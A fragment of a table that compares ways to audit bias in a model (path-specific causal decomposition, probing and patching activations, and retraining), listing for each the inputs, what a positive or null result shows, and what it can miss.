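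| Path-specific decomposition | Scores for a realistic population and a causal graph | An average effect by the estimated route | No detectable average effect by that route | Effects that cancel between people, mistakes in grouping or in the graph |
| Internal measurement | Activations, with or without copying between runs | A probe shows encoding; a change in the decision after copying shows use | No signal or effect at the tested place | Other layers, tokens and directions |
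| Retraining | The edited model and new training data | The model can learn or regain the bias | The bias did not return with this training | Whether the model used the attribute before retraining |
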